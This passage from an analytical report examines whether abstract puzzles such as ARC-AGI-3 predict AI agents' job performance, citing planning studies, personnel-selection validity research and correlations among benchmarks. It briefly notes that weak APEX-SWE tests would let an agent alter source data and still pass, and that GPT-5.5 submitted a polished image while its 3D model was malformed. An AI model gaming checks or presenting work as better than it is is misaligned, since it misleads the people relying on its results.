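| Stack blocks | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Unlock a door | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Go to an object | 97% | 94% | 29% |

The last two tasks are so easy that random words hardly affected performance on one of them. The misleading names still made most attempts fail, even though a conventional solver confirmed that every renamed problem had a solution.

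DeepSeek-R1 could still understand these problems. When the researchers asked it to work out what each name in the go-to-an-object task meant, it usually succeeded, and it then planned well using its own translation. But it didn't translate the names unprompted while planning. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had barely benefited from a complete dictionary, so models seem to have become better at using a translation.

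Feedback also helped. In the go-to-an-object task, the success rate with misleading names rose from 29% to 92% when DeepSeek-R1 chose one action at a time and saw the result. For stacking blocks, it rose from 33% to 76% when a checker pointed out mistakes and the model could revise its plan. Agents normally see the results of their actions, so a test that requires a complete plan upfront probably exaggerates how much strange names would hurt them. Even with feedback, though, misleading names caused almost half of the step-by-step attempts at the door task to fail.

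In *EvoPlan* (2026), misleading words were again harder than nonsense. Its system uses a language model to propose plans and separate software to check them. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, it solved every Blocksworld problem when the names were ordinary words or gibberish, but only 76.7% when they were misleading English words. However, o1-preview scored higher on Mystery words than on random strings, so which kind is harder may depend on the model or on how the prompt states the rules.

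At work, names are usually helpful because people choose them to be. But a company might have a button marked "archive" that permanently deletes a record, or a price field that leaves out tax. An agent that trusts such labels too readily could do worse than one that checks what the button does or what the price includes. ARC's puzzles don't measure how much good names help an agent or whether it can notice misleading ones.

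### The same games and deliveries in another format

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink et al., 2026) changes the presentation of ARC-AGI-3 without adding familiar meaning. The benchmark has 70 games in which the player sees a short string of characters and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The researchers also made five extra games that copy the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as such strings allow.

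Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in March, cleared every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The medians were 24 and 23, so both took about the same number of steps on a typical level, and a few long attempts presumably raised the average for people.

This makes it hard to argue that Gemini couldn't discover rules of this kind. But it doesn't show how much the pictures contributed to Gemini's earlier failure, because other things changed too. The new set-up let the model keep its reasoning between moves, unlike the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. Some of the original puzzles also depend on two-dimensional space and have no exact equivalent in a line of text. Battleday and colleagues describe the comparison as crude, and the text games may be easier.

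Another result raises doubts about high ARC-AGI-3 scores. Prime Agent, a commercial agent system running Claude Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. But on the two hardest of DiG-bench's seven difficulty levels, it did no better than Opus 5 in a basic harness. Whatever the system added for ARC's games didn't help with these games, which also involve discovering rules.

*DualWorldBench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests delivery planning, in which an agent must collect and deliver items without carrying too many at once. One part, TextWorld, gives everything as text and adds deadlines and new orders. The other, SimWorld, uses scenes with walls and corridors. Comparing scores between the two would be misleading, because SimWorld has no deadlines or new orders and all its deliveries are worth the same.

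SimWorld's own results allow a closer comparison. Each model received the same deliveries either as text with coordinates or as a marked map. The table shows how often each model produced a plan that broke no rules.

| Model | Text | Map image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | 12.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.8% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini narrowly beats GPT-5.6 Sol on text but fails almost completely with the map. Switching from text to a map therefore changes the models' ranking, whereas removing meaning in the planning tests did not. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap in valid plans between text and map has disappeared, but its routes were still less efficient with the map. They were 39% longer than the best possible, compared with 13% longer with text.

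Poor visual perception may be only part of the problem. GPT-5.4-mini correctly answered a little over half of the questions about distances and walkable routes on the maps, but only 6.3% of those that required a full delivery plan. Across all formats, the most common errors that made plans invalid were doing things in the wrong order and losing track of what the agent was carrying.

### Meaning that players bring to the grids

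Removing familiar things from a puzzle doesn't stop solvers from thinking about them. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They compared 144 completed human games with 119 successful runs by language-model agents in custom harnesses, including Schema.

People compared something in the game to something outside it in 25.7% of their games, and the agents did so in 21.8%. One player thought an object was a teleporting pipe from Super Mario, tried it, and dropped the idea when nothing happened. One agent compared a game to peg solitaire.

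Such knowledge seldom helped players work out in advance how a game worked. People recognised only 4.0% of the mechanisms before seeing them in operation, and the agents between 7.3% and 11.3%, depending on the system. ARC's designers seem to have largely succeeded in making players learn by acting. The agents' figures may be somewhat higher because they guessed better or had more experience of similar games, or because they write down far more of their reasoning than people say aloud.

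People and agents also described and explored the games differently. Half of the human recordings contained a description that left the details open, such as saying that an enemy "follows" the player, compared with 14.3% of the agents' runs. When acting to gather information, people explored without a particular theory in mind about 41% of the time, compared with 11% for the agents.

Liu and colleagues kept only successful games, so their figures can't show whether analogies help. In ARC Prize's replays of failed games, models keep relying on a resemblance to Tetris or Pong. Familiar ideas evidently appear in both good and bad play, and a good player drops them when the evidence contradicts them.

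*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) is a set of 200 puzzles that puts familiar meaning back onto the grids. Its hidden rules are based on things such as shadows, pulleys, candles and tides. In one puzzle, teal cells are ice, red cells are hot water and blue cells are cold water. When ice touches hot water, both turn into cold water, and the total number of cells stays the same. Someone who recognises this as melting ice immediately understands most of the rule.

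Undergraduates got 58.4% of their answers exactly right in a single attempt. The best model, GPT 5.2, solved 48.3% of the tasks, counting any success in up to 12 attempts, so the gap is larger than the difference between these figures. Among the others, Gemini 3 Pro solved 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 7.2%. All the models ran with their default reasoning settings, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage.

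People who named a suitable real-world analogy were more likely to get the answer right (correlation 0.39). In the pulley puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro always found the right analogy and solved 67% of the puzzles, while GPT 5.2 never found it and solved none. These results fit the idea that familiar meaning helps, but solvers could also have worked out the rule first and then named the analogy.

ARCANA doesn't include versions of its puzzles without the familiar meaning, so its scores can't directly measure how much that meaning helps. Shuffling the colours would be a simple way to start testing this. If red cells stood for ice and teal cells for hot water, the rule would be just as regular but much harder to recognise as melting.

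### Why unstated rules matter

In the planning tests, the prompt states every rule, so a name such as "pick up" makes the rules easier to follow but tells a careful reader nothing new. A sufficiently good reasoner can therefore do without familiar names, and the share of tasks that the best models lose without them has shrunk from about half with o1-preview to 6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests differ in difficulty, but that probably doesn't explain such a large improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro was available by March 2026, so today's best models may lose even less.

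In Dubey's game, nobody tells the player the rules. The picture of a key supplies information that the player would otherwise have to discover by trial and error, and better reasoning can replace only some of that information. Such information can help a lot. In DiG-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the 70 games when it had to discover the rules and 69 when the researchers described the rules in plain language, without hints about strategy.

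Handling refunds is more like playing Dubey's game than solving Blocksworld. The shop may give its agent a written policy, but it won't explain that a person who writes "never mind, found it" no longer wants a replacement. The agent knows this from the ordinary meaning of the words. A grid puzzle measures how well the agent would cope without that knowledge, which is useful for the rare case where nothing familiar applies but less useful for everyday requests.

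On tasks whose rules are fully stated, stronger models have narrowed the gap between scores with and without familiar meaning, and the scores without it ranked models correctly. The evidence for tasks with unstated rules comes mainly from people. Researchers could test whether the ranking holds there too by giving a range of models the same unfamiliar shop software twice, once with its real labels and once with meaningless ones, and checking whether the same models score highest both times.

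## Abstract tests and job performance in people

Human recruitment is the best precedent for judging workers by abstract puzzles. ARC follows the tradition of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which a candidate picks the missing piece of a design that has nothing to do with any job. Even so, people who score well on reasoning tests tend to do somewhat better at work. Psychologists overestimated this link for decades, however, and it may depend on things that people share but AI systems lack.

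### Why unrelated tests agree

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Researchers have since found the same pattern across many tests and populations. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic and matrix reasoning puzzles.

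Because scores on different tests are correlated, a single number can summarise many of the differences between people. This number, called the general factor or g, is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that g typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation. A test that correlates strongly with g therefore gives some information about abilities that none of its questions require.

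Psychologists still disagree about why people's scores on different tests correlate. Spearman proposed that a single "mental energy" contributes to all of them. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because different tests share some of those abilities. A newer theory holds that abilities help each other grow, as when a child who reads well finds it easier to learn mathematics. On the last two views, g summarises the scores but does not cause them. If the correlation comes from the way people develop, a machine built differently need not show it.

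The overlap matters to employers because most jobs require a mix of abilities. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, estimated the correlation between general ability tests and job performance at 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The estimate came from data on more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs.

Schmidt and Hunter attribute most of this relation to learning. People with higher scores acquire more job knowledge, and acquire it faster, which makes them better workers. In nonsupervisory jobs, the direct effect of ability on performance was only about a fifth as large as its effect through job knowledge.

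Most of this evidence doesn't come from purely abstract tests. The 0.51 figure comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery, whose general score includes vocabulary and arithmetic. But *Human Cognitive Abilities* (Kostal, 2019), a thesis that combines 1,030 studies, found no major difference in how well tests of abstract reasoning and tests of acquired knowledge predict job performance. Earlier work had suggested that knowledge tests predict it better. If Kostal is right, abstract puzzles predict people's job performance about as well as other ability tests do.

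### The correction for range restriction

Employers can see how well someone works only after hiring them, which creates a statistical problem called range restriction. If a company turns away everyone with a low test score, the people it hires have similar scores, and the test seems to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants.

Suppose test scores correlate 0.50 with job performance among applicants, and a company hires the top half by score. The spread of scores is 40% narrower among those hired than among all applicants, and the correlation falls to about 0.33. A researcher who knows both spreads can calculate the original 0.50 from the 0.33.

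Researchers often don't know how widely the applicants' scores varied. In *The Influence of Individual and Team Cognitive Ability*, nuclear plant operators averaged 111 on Raven's matrices with a standard deviation of 10.5. If the scores use the usual scale, the general population averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so the operators' scores varied much less than the public's. But few people with low scores may have applied for the job, in which case using the public's spread in place of the applicants' would make the correction too large.

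The 0.51 depends on a correction of this sort. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces how Hunter arrived at it. The correlation in the raw data was 0.28. Hunter raised it to 0.36 because supervisors' ratings are an unreliable measure of performance, then to 0.51 to correct for range restriction. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled employees from all the jobs and used the spread of their test scores as the spread among applicants for each job.

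Sackett and colleagues accept the first step but reject the second. Most studies of hiring tests give the test to current employees, whom the company chose in some other way, such as by interview. If interview results correlate 0.5 with test scores and the company takes the top 30%, the spread of test scores narrows by only about 10%. Hunter's correction assumed that it had narrowed by a third. To narrow it that much, companies would have to be extremely selective and use methods that nearly duplicated the test.

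Leaving out the second step and adding other collections of studies lowers the estimate to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which covers 40,740 people in studies from this century, gives an estimate of 0.22.

Cucina and Hayes defend the higher figure in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023). They point out that employment offices used the battery to match unemployed people to suitable jobs, so the whole workforce was a reasonable comparison. But they concede that the correlation with supervisors' ratings may be lower when an employer chooses among its own applicants, which is the situation most like choosing between AI models.

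Their better objection is that supervisors' ratings reflect more than job performance. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* lists several other influences, including an employee's height and facial attractiveness. In older studies reanalysed by Cucina and Hayes, ability correlated 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but 0.49 with hands-on tests of the work, even without a correction for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues reply that a hands-on test, such as fixing a broken radio while someone watches, shows what people can do at their best rather than what they do over months. Employers have reason to care about both. For AI agents, a supervisor's personal biases would matter less, but reliability over many months would matter just as much.

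Range restriction would also affect studies of AI. The leading models all score above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 when run with their makers' own tools. Even if the scores tracked usefulness well across models from the past five years, they would do little to help a buyer choose among the leading ones.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means for two candidates

Suppose an employer hires whichever of two random applicants has the higher test score. If scores and job performance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the employer picks the better worker with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. For a correlation of 0.3, this is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

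The table applies the formula to the revised estimates. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists these alongside Schmidt and Hunter's estimates.

| Basis for hiring | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance of picking the better worker (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
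| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

Even a large gap in test scores does not reliably predict which applicant will be the better worker. If test scores and job performance have a correlation of 0.3, a candidate who outscores 98% of applicants has only about a 67% chance of outperforming an applicant with an average score.

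Such a weak predictor can still be valuable to a company that hires many people. Schmidt and Hunter's formula for the average gain in output multiplies the test's correlation with job performance by the standard deviation of workers' output and by the average test score of those hired (in standard deviations above the applicants' average). In skilled jobs, the standard deviation of output is about 32% of the average, so hiring the top half of applicants by a test with a correlation of 0.3 would raise output by nearly 8%.

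A company choosing an AI agent usually picks one model and uses it for thousands of tasks, so good and bad choices don't average out as they do across a hundred hires. If ARC scores predicted agents' work about as well as ability tests predict people's, the company could use them to decide which model to try first, but it would still need to run the trial.

### Tests that use a piece of the job

In a work sample, the candidate does part of the job under standard conditions, as when a mechanic repairs a faulty engine. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) explains that an abstract test provides a sign of some underlying trait, whereas a work sample directly measures a small part of the performance the employer wants to predict.

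For years, work samples appeared to be the best available predictor of job performance. *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) reported a correlation of 0.54. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth and colleagues, 2005) found serious flaws in the older evidence. An influential review had counted written knowledge tests as work samples. Some studies had compared only the best and worst thirds of workers, which inflates a correlation, and in others the people rating performance already knew the test results. With stricter rules for including studies, the correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for unreliable ratings.

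In the older data, work sample tests, in which people do part of the job, predict later performance only slightly better than general ability tests do, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.31. Roth and colleagues had too little information to correct for range restriction, so the true figure for work samples may be somewhat higher. Sackett and colleagues now rank job-specific tests highest, but even a realistic test leaves most of the differences between workers unexplained.

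Domain-grounded simulators are the closest equivalent of work samples for AI agents, but even a realistic simulator can mislead if its tests don't check whether the work is correct. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In one, the agent must write a program that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six automatic tests check that the program runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list. In 13 of the 25 tasks, an agent could alter the source data and still pass. A work sample for mechanics would have the same problem if the examiner checked that the bonnet was closed but did not start the engine.

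### Why the human result may not carry over

A reasoning test for job applicants can leave out everyday knowledge, such as that a broken cup is useless or that customers dislike waiting, because this knowledge hardly differs between candidates. Every applicant has a body, grew up among other people and has bought things in shops.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that AI systems offer "no safe common foundation" of this kind. Specialised grid solvers are the clearest example. Vakde's small network solves ARC puzzles but cannot read. The human studies contain no such cases, because no applicant could do well on Raven's matrices without ever having encountered language.

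The explanation by learning also doesn't fully apply to AI models. A person who reasons well has spent years using that ability to acquire knowledge, so a reasoning score is also evidence of what the person knows. A model's knowledge depends heavily on what its developer put into the training data, which makes its reasoning score weaker evidence of what it knows.

Developers can also train models on ARC-style puzzles far more extensively than any applicant can practice for a hiring test.

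Measurement invariance is at risk here. A test has this property for two groups if people with the same ability can expect the same score regardless of group. An arithmetic test full of long English sentences lacks it for native speakers and recent immigrants, because an immigrant who is equally good at arithmetic will score lower.

The ConceptARC study gives good reason to doubt that grid puzzles meet this condition for people and models. The models' scores overstated their grasp of the intended rules when the puzzles were presented as text and understated it when they were presented as pictures.

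Someone choosing between two AI models by their test scores needs the scores to mean the same thing for both models, even if they mean something different for people. But scores aren't always comparable in this way. On ARC-AGI-2, a tiny network trained from scratch scored within about two points of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, though on a different set of the puzzles. Nobody would infer from this that the two have similar general ability. Even a test that measures the same thing in every model may not predict how well they do a job, since the job may depend mostly on something else.

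### How much current models have in common

Defenders of ARC can reasonably reply that a buyer can leave out the specialised solvers and compare only general models. Developers trained these models on overlapping collections of internet text, as Krakauer notes, and the models all know everyday things such as what a refund is. If their everyday knowledge is roughly equal, a test that leaves it out may still detect the differences that matter, as it does with people.

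A study by Prunty and colleagues, published in August 2026, offers some support for this. The researchers try to match what AI systems can do with what jobs require by describing both with the same list of mental abilities. They compare their approach to predicting whether an athlete will clear a new bar from how high the athlete can jump, which works better than predicting it from an 85% success rate at unknown heights.

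To find the height of each "bar", the researchers had two language models rate about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks on how much of each ability they demanded, from 0 to 5. The researchers started with 18 abilities, dropped two on which the models' ratings disagreed too much, and merged the rest into eight groups of abilities that tended to occur together. A statistical model then estimated each AI system's level in each group from the questions it got right and wrong.

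The match also depends on ratings from 410 workers in six broad occupational areas. They chose the five activities that mattered most in their jobs, such as solving problems or building rapport. For each activity, they picked five essential abilities and divided 100 points among them. An AI system's suitability for an activity is the average of the system's ability levels, weighted by these points.

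All six systems, from Google and OpenAI, were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning actions and reasoning about objects. They differed relatively little in knowledge and language. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out most in planning actions, where its level was 4.25, compared with 2.37 for the next best system.

This pattern supports the defenders' argument, because ARC-AGI-3 also requires planning but not specialised knowledge. But the study included no ARC tests, so it can't show whether ARC scores reflect the planning ability that set Gemini apart. Its sample was also small, with six systems from two companies.

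Matching abilities to activities made little difference to the ranking. Workers gave high weights to planning, memory and language in nearly every activity, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18. Lower in the ranking, the order changed mainly for social activities. For example, GPT-4o mini led the weaker four systems at building rapport. For most activities, a buyer choosing among these six systems would have done as well with a single overall score.

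The method also measures how important an ability is, but not how much of it the work requires. Language matters a great deal in answering a refund request, but the reply may need only simple sentences that every model can write. The workers also described what a person needs for the work, and an AI system may do it differently. For instance, programmers rely on planning and practised skills, while a model may rely more on patterns in code it has seen.

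Prunty and colleagues tested their statistical model on 20 simulated AI systems with known abilities, and it estimated their relative strengths well. But the simulated systems followed the statistical model's assumptions, so the test doesn't show that real systems follow them too. The researchers also tested the six AI models without the tools and external memory that agents use at work, and the benchmarks were mostly text and involved little long-term planning or tool use.

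The largest gap is that nobody compared the suitability scores with how well the systems did any of the jobs. Prunty and colleagues offer the scores only as a guide to which tasks are worth piloting. For people, employers recorded how tens of thousands of employees performed, so psychologists can argue about whether the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.51, 0.31 or 0.22.

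## Whether AI benchmark scores rise and fall together

Researchers rarely have the kind of job performance records for AI models that employers have for people, but they do have many models' scores on many benchmarks. These scores can show whether tests with little in common still rank models in much the same order. If the rankings are similar, an ARC score could help predict how well an agent does its work even if the puzzles don't resemble that work, just as a reasoning test helps predict how well a job applicant will perform.

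### How closely the rankings agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how its benchmarks rank models. It used rank correlations, which depend only on the order in which two tests put the models. The median across all pairs of tests was 0.73. Within and between categories such as mathematics and coding, the medians were 0.79 and 0.68. (Epoch's summary and its methods note disagree about which figure is which, but the difference is small either way.)

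AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, so one number can stand in for many scores. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single weighted sum of scores captures about half the variation in the results, much like the general factor in human intelligence tests. Epoch estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more closely correlated than they are.

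A second, much weaker dimension separates some job-like tasks from other tests. Models that score high on it are relatively good at office work in a simulated company and at operating a computer's desktop, but relatively bad at understanding video, picture puzzles about physics and very hard mathematics. Epoch calls this dimension "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models took the top five places. It barely stands out from noise, but if it is real, it would make some models better at office work than their general level suggests, which is the sort of difference that critics of ARC have in mind.

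Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether benchmarks modelled on paid work measure anything that other benchmarks miss. Zhu used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all models in the same harness. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate work, including professional tasks and customer service. The main analysis used the 96 configurations that had all twelve scores.

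The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, and the work-like tests correlated almost as strongly with the academic ones as with each other. The scores showed evidence of only one general factor under a standard statistical rule, so the work-like tests did not form a separate factor.

Zhu then hid one work-like benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Summarising them with three factors raised this to 81%, a small but probably real gain. But the three factors also predicted the academic benchmarks better than the average did, and their advantage disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, so the gain doesn't show that work needs a special ability. The eleven included the other three work-like benchmarks, so the 77% probably overstates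 how well academic benchmarks alone would have predicted the hidden scores.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure what they are labelled as measuring. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, models' scores on two reasoning tests should correlate more strongly than their scores on a reasoning test and a knowledge test, but often they did not. Of the capabilities, only summarisation was clearly distinct.

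In some cases, how a test scored answers affected model rankings more than what it was meant to measure. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever their subject. Some benchmarks also seem to measure something other than their stated subject. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong through prejudice or careless reading. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy are closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests.

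### Newer models are better at nearly everything

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Release date produces the same kind of correlation between AI benchmark scores. The table gives scores on two invented tests.

| Model | Released | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2024 | 10% | 20% |
| Q | 2024 | 15% | 15% |
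| R | 2024 | 20% | 10% |
| S | 2026 | 80% | 90% |
| T | 2026 | 85% | 85% |
| U | 2026 | 90% | 80% |

Across all six models, the rank correlation is 0.54, and the ordinary correlation, which also accounts for the size of the differences, is 0.97. But within each year, the two tests rank the models in exactly opposite orders. Among the 2026 models, the winner of test A would therefore be the worst choice for a job like test B.

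A partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left once release date is taken out. If tests A and B correlate with each other at *r*(AB), and with the date at *r*(AD) and *r*(BD), the formula is:

partial correlation = (*r*(AB) − *r*(AD) × *r*(BD)) / √((1 − *r*(AD)²) × (1 − *r*(BD)²))

In Zhu's data, release date explains 50.5% of the variation in the general factor, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.71. Suppose two benchmarks each correlate that strongly with release date, and correlate with each other at the average of 0.79. Their partial correlation, controlling for release date, is then (0.79 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.58.

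Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for job applicants, a correlation of 0.58 gives a 70% chance that the model with the higher score on one test also has the higher score on the other. A correlation of 0.79 would give a 79% chance. The partial correlation depends heavily on how strongly each benchmark's scores correlate with the date. It would be 0.67 if both of those correlations were 0.6, but only 0.24 if both were 0.85.

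Zhu made a similar adjustment to all twelve benchmarks at once, and the first factor's share of their shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the fall is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no fall at all, but one factor still dominated after the adjustment. Benchmark scores therefore seem to rise and fall together for some reason besides the passage of time.

Some of the correlation that the adjustment removes is real, because newer models are better at both kinds of task. This shared trend can help forecast when agents will be able to do a certain job, but it can't help someone choose between two models released in the same month.

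### Are grid puzzles part of the pattern?

These studies show that scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together, but not whether scores on grid puzzles follow the same pattern. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents, following instructions and work-like tasks, but include no grid puzzles. Desai and colleagues used single-turn tasks, which excludes games such as those in ARC-AGI-3, and they report no result for ARC. ARC is also missing from the lists of benchmarks that account for most of the weight in Epoch's two dimensions.

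Epoch AI has since added ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 to its Capabilities Index, which combines 59 benchmarks into one score per model. But the index is built on the assumption that its benchmarks all measure a single ability, so including ARC doesn't show that ARC measures it too. In the earlier comparison, some benchmarks tracked the index much less closely than others, with correlations ranging from 0.46 to 0.96.

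The unusual format of grid puzzles could also weaken the link between their scores and those of other benchmarks. Few other benchmarks present a task as rows of coloured cells, and the findings on score formats suggest that such differences affect rankings. The natural next step is to compare ARC directly with tests of paid work, leaving out the specialised solvers.

### Two tests built from paid work

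OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers. One task is to produce a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with the right microphones and monitors for each of the five musicians. Epoch AI explains that an expert in the occupation compares a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses OpenAI's tasks but compares the models with each other. It converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, so it shows which model does better work but not how close any of them comes to a professional.

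The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours, an average of 25 each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

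The best automation rate was 2.5% when the test came out. Less than a year later, it reached 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. The test has 240 projects, so first and second place differ by one project.

Checking this work takes skill too. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.25%. The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A measure can therefore rank models well but be badly misleading about whether an agent can do the work.

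Neither test measures work in a real job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on them to correlate with practical usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't mean that an agent could take over a profession. Still, of the benchmarks with public scores for many models, these are among the closest to real-world performance, which is what an ARC score would have to predict.

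### ARC next to GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

The next table combines these results with models' ARC-AGI-3 scores under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness. The GDPval column covers only the fifteen highest-rated configurations, at each model's best setting.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GDPval-AA v2.1 (Elo) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – | 4.17% |
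| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – | 6.25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1730 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | – | 20.83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1767 | 17.92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 1866 | 21.25% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 1830 | – |

None of the seven models has a result in all three columns, so a three-way comparison isn't possible. Ratings from the previous version of the GDPval leaderboard can't fill the gaps, because the scale has changed. In June, Artificial Analysis rated Opus 4.8 at 1890, which is higher than any rating on the current list, including those of several newer models from the same company.

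Three models have both an ARC score and a Remote Labor Index score. Astra comes first on both, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 swap second and third place, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. This is almost worthless as evidence, because half of the six possible orders of three models would give a correlation of at least 0.5. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are also only 0.07 percentage points apart on ARC, and GPT-5.5 had a stronger set-up for the freelance projects. The three models' automation rates on the Remote Labor Index rise in order of release, so release date predicts their ranking better than ARC does.

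Two models have both an ARC score and a GDPval rating. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5 on both, but it is also four months newer. OpenAI's models lead ARC-AGI-3 when run with the company's own tools, yet none is among the top fifteen configurations on the GDPval list. This may indicate a mismatch between the benchmarks, but OpenAI's models could be absent either because they scored lower or because Artificial Analysis hadn't rated them.

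*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WitnessBench, another set of grid puzzles, in which the player draws a path across a grid and has to discover hidden rules about which paths are valid. The researchers tested 18 models in the same harness and scored them, as ARC-AGI-3 does, by how few actions they needed compared with people. Three of the models also have an automation rate, which allows a second small comparison.

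| Model | WitnessBench, first 5 levels | WitnessBench, all 20 levels | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 | 11.3 | 20.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8 | 1.8 | 8.3% |

The rank correlation with freelance work is 0.5 if only the first five levels of each puzzle game count, and 1 if all twenty do. The sample is far too small if such a minor choice changes the result this much. Even with ten models, an observed correlation of 0.7 would be consistent with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Fifty models would narrow that range to roughly 0.5 to 0.8, though researchers would still have to separate out the effect of release date.

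The two sets of grid puzzles don't always rank models in the same order either. Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness, but slightly lower on the first five levels of WitnessBench (27.6 against 30.6). Astra was ahead again over all twenty levels.

### Do tests of common sense predict better?

A test full of everyday meaning might predict performance on other tasks better than a grid does. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this with four popular multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense, which ask, for example, how an everyday situation is likely to continue or what someone probably intends. They ran 23 open-weight models on these benchmarks and on eight other tasks that also require understanding things left unsaid, such as recognising an indirect request.

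Benchmark scores predicted performance on two of the eight tasks fairly consistently. In one, the model has to work out what a person with a mistaken belief will think or do. In the other, it has to keep track of physical changes through a sequence of actions. Both tasks resemble the benchmarks because the model has to pick the option that fits a described situation. Benchmark scores had no reliable positive correlation with performance on indirect requests and several other tasks. On one task that involves inferring what a speaker implies, some of the correlations were negative.

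On average, a model's rank changed by six places between a commonsense benchmark and another task. If the two rankings were unrelated, the average change among 23 models would be just under eight places, so the benchmark rankings predicted the task rankings only a little better than random ones would. The top three models on a benchmark were seldom the top three on a task.

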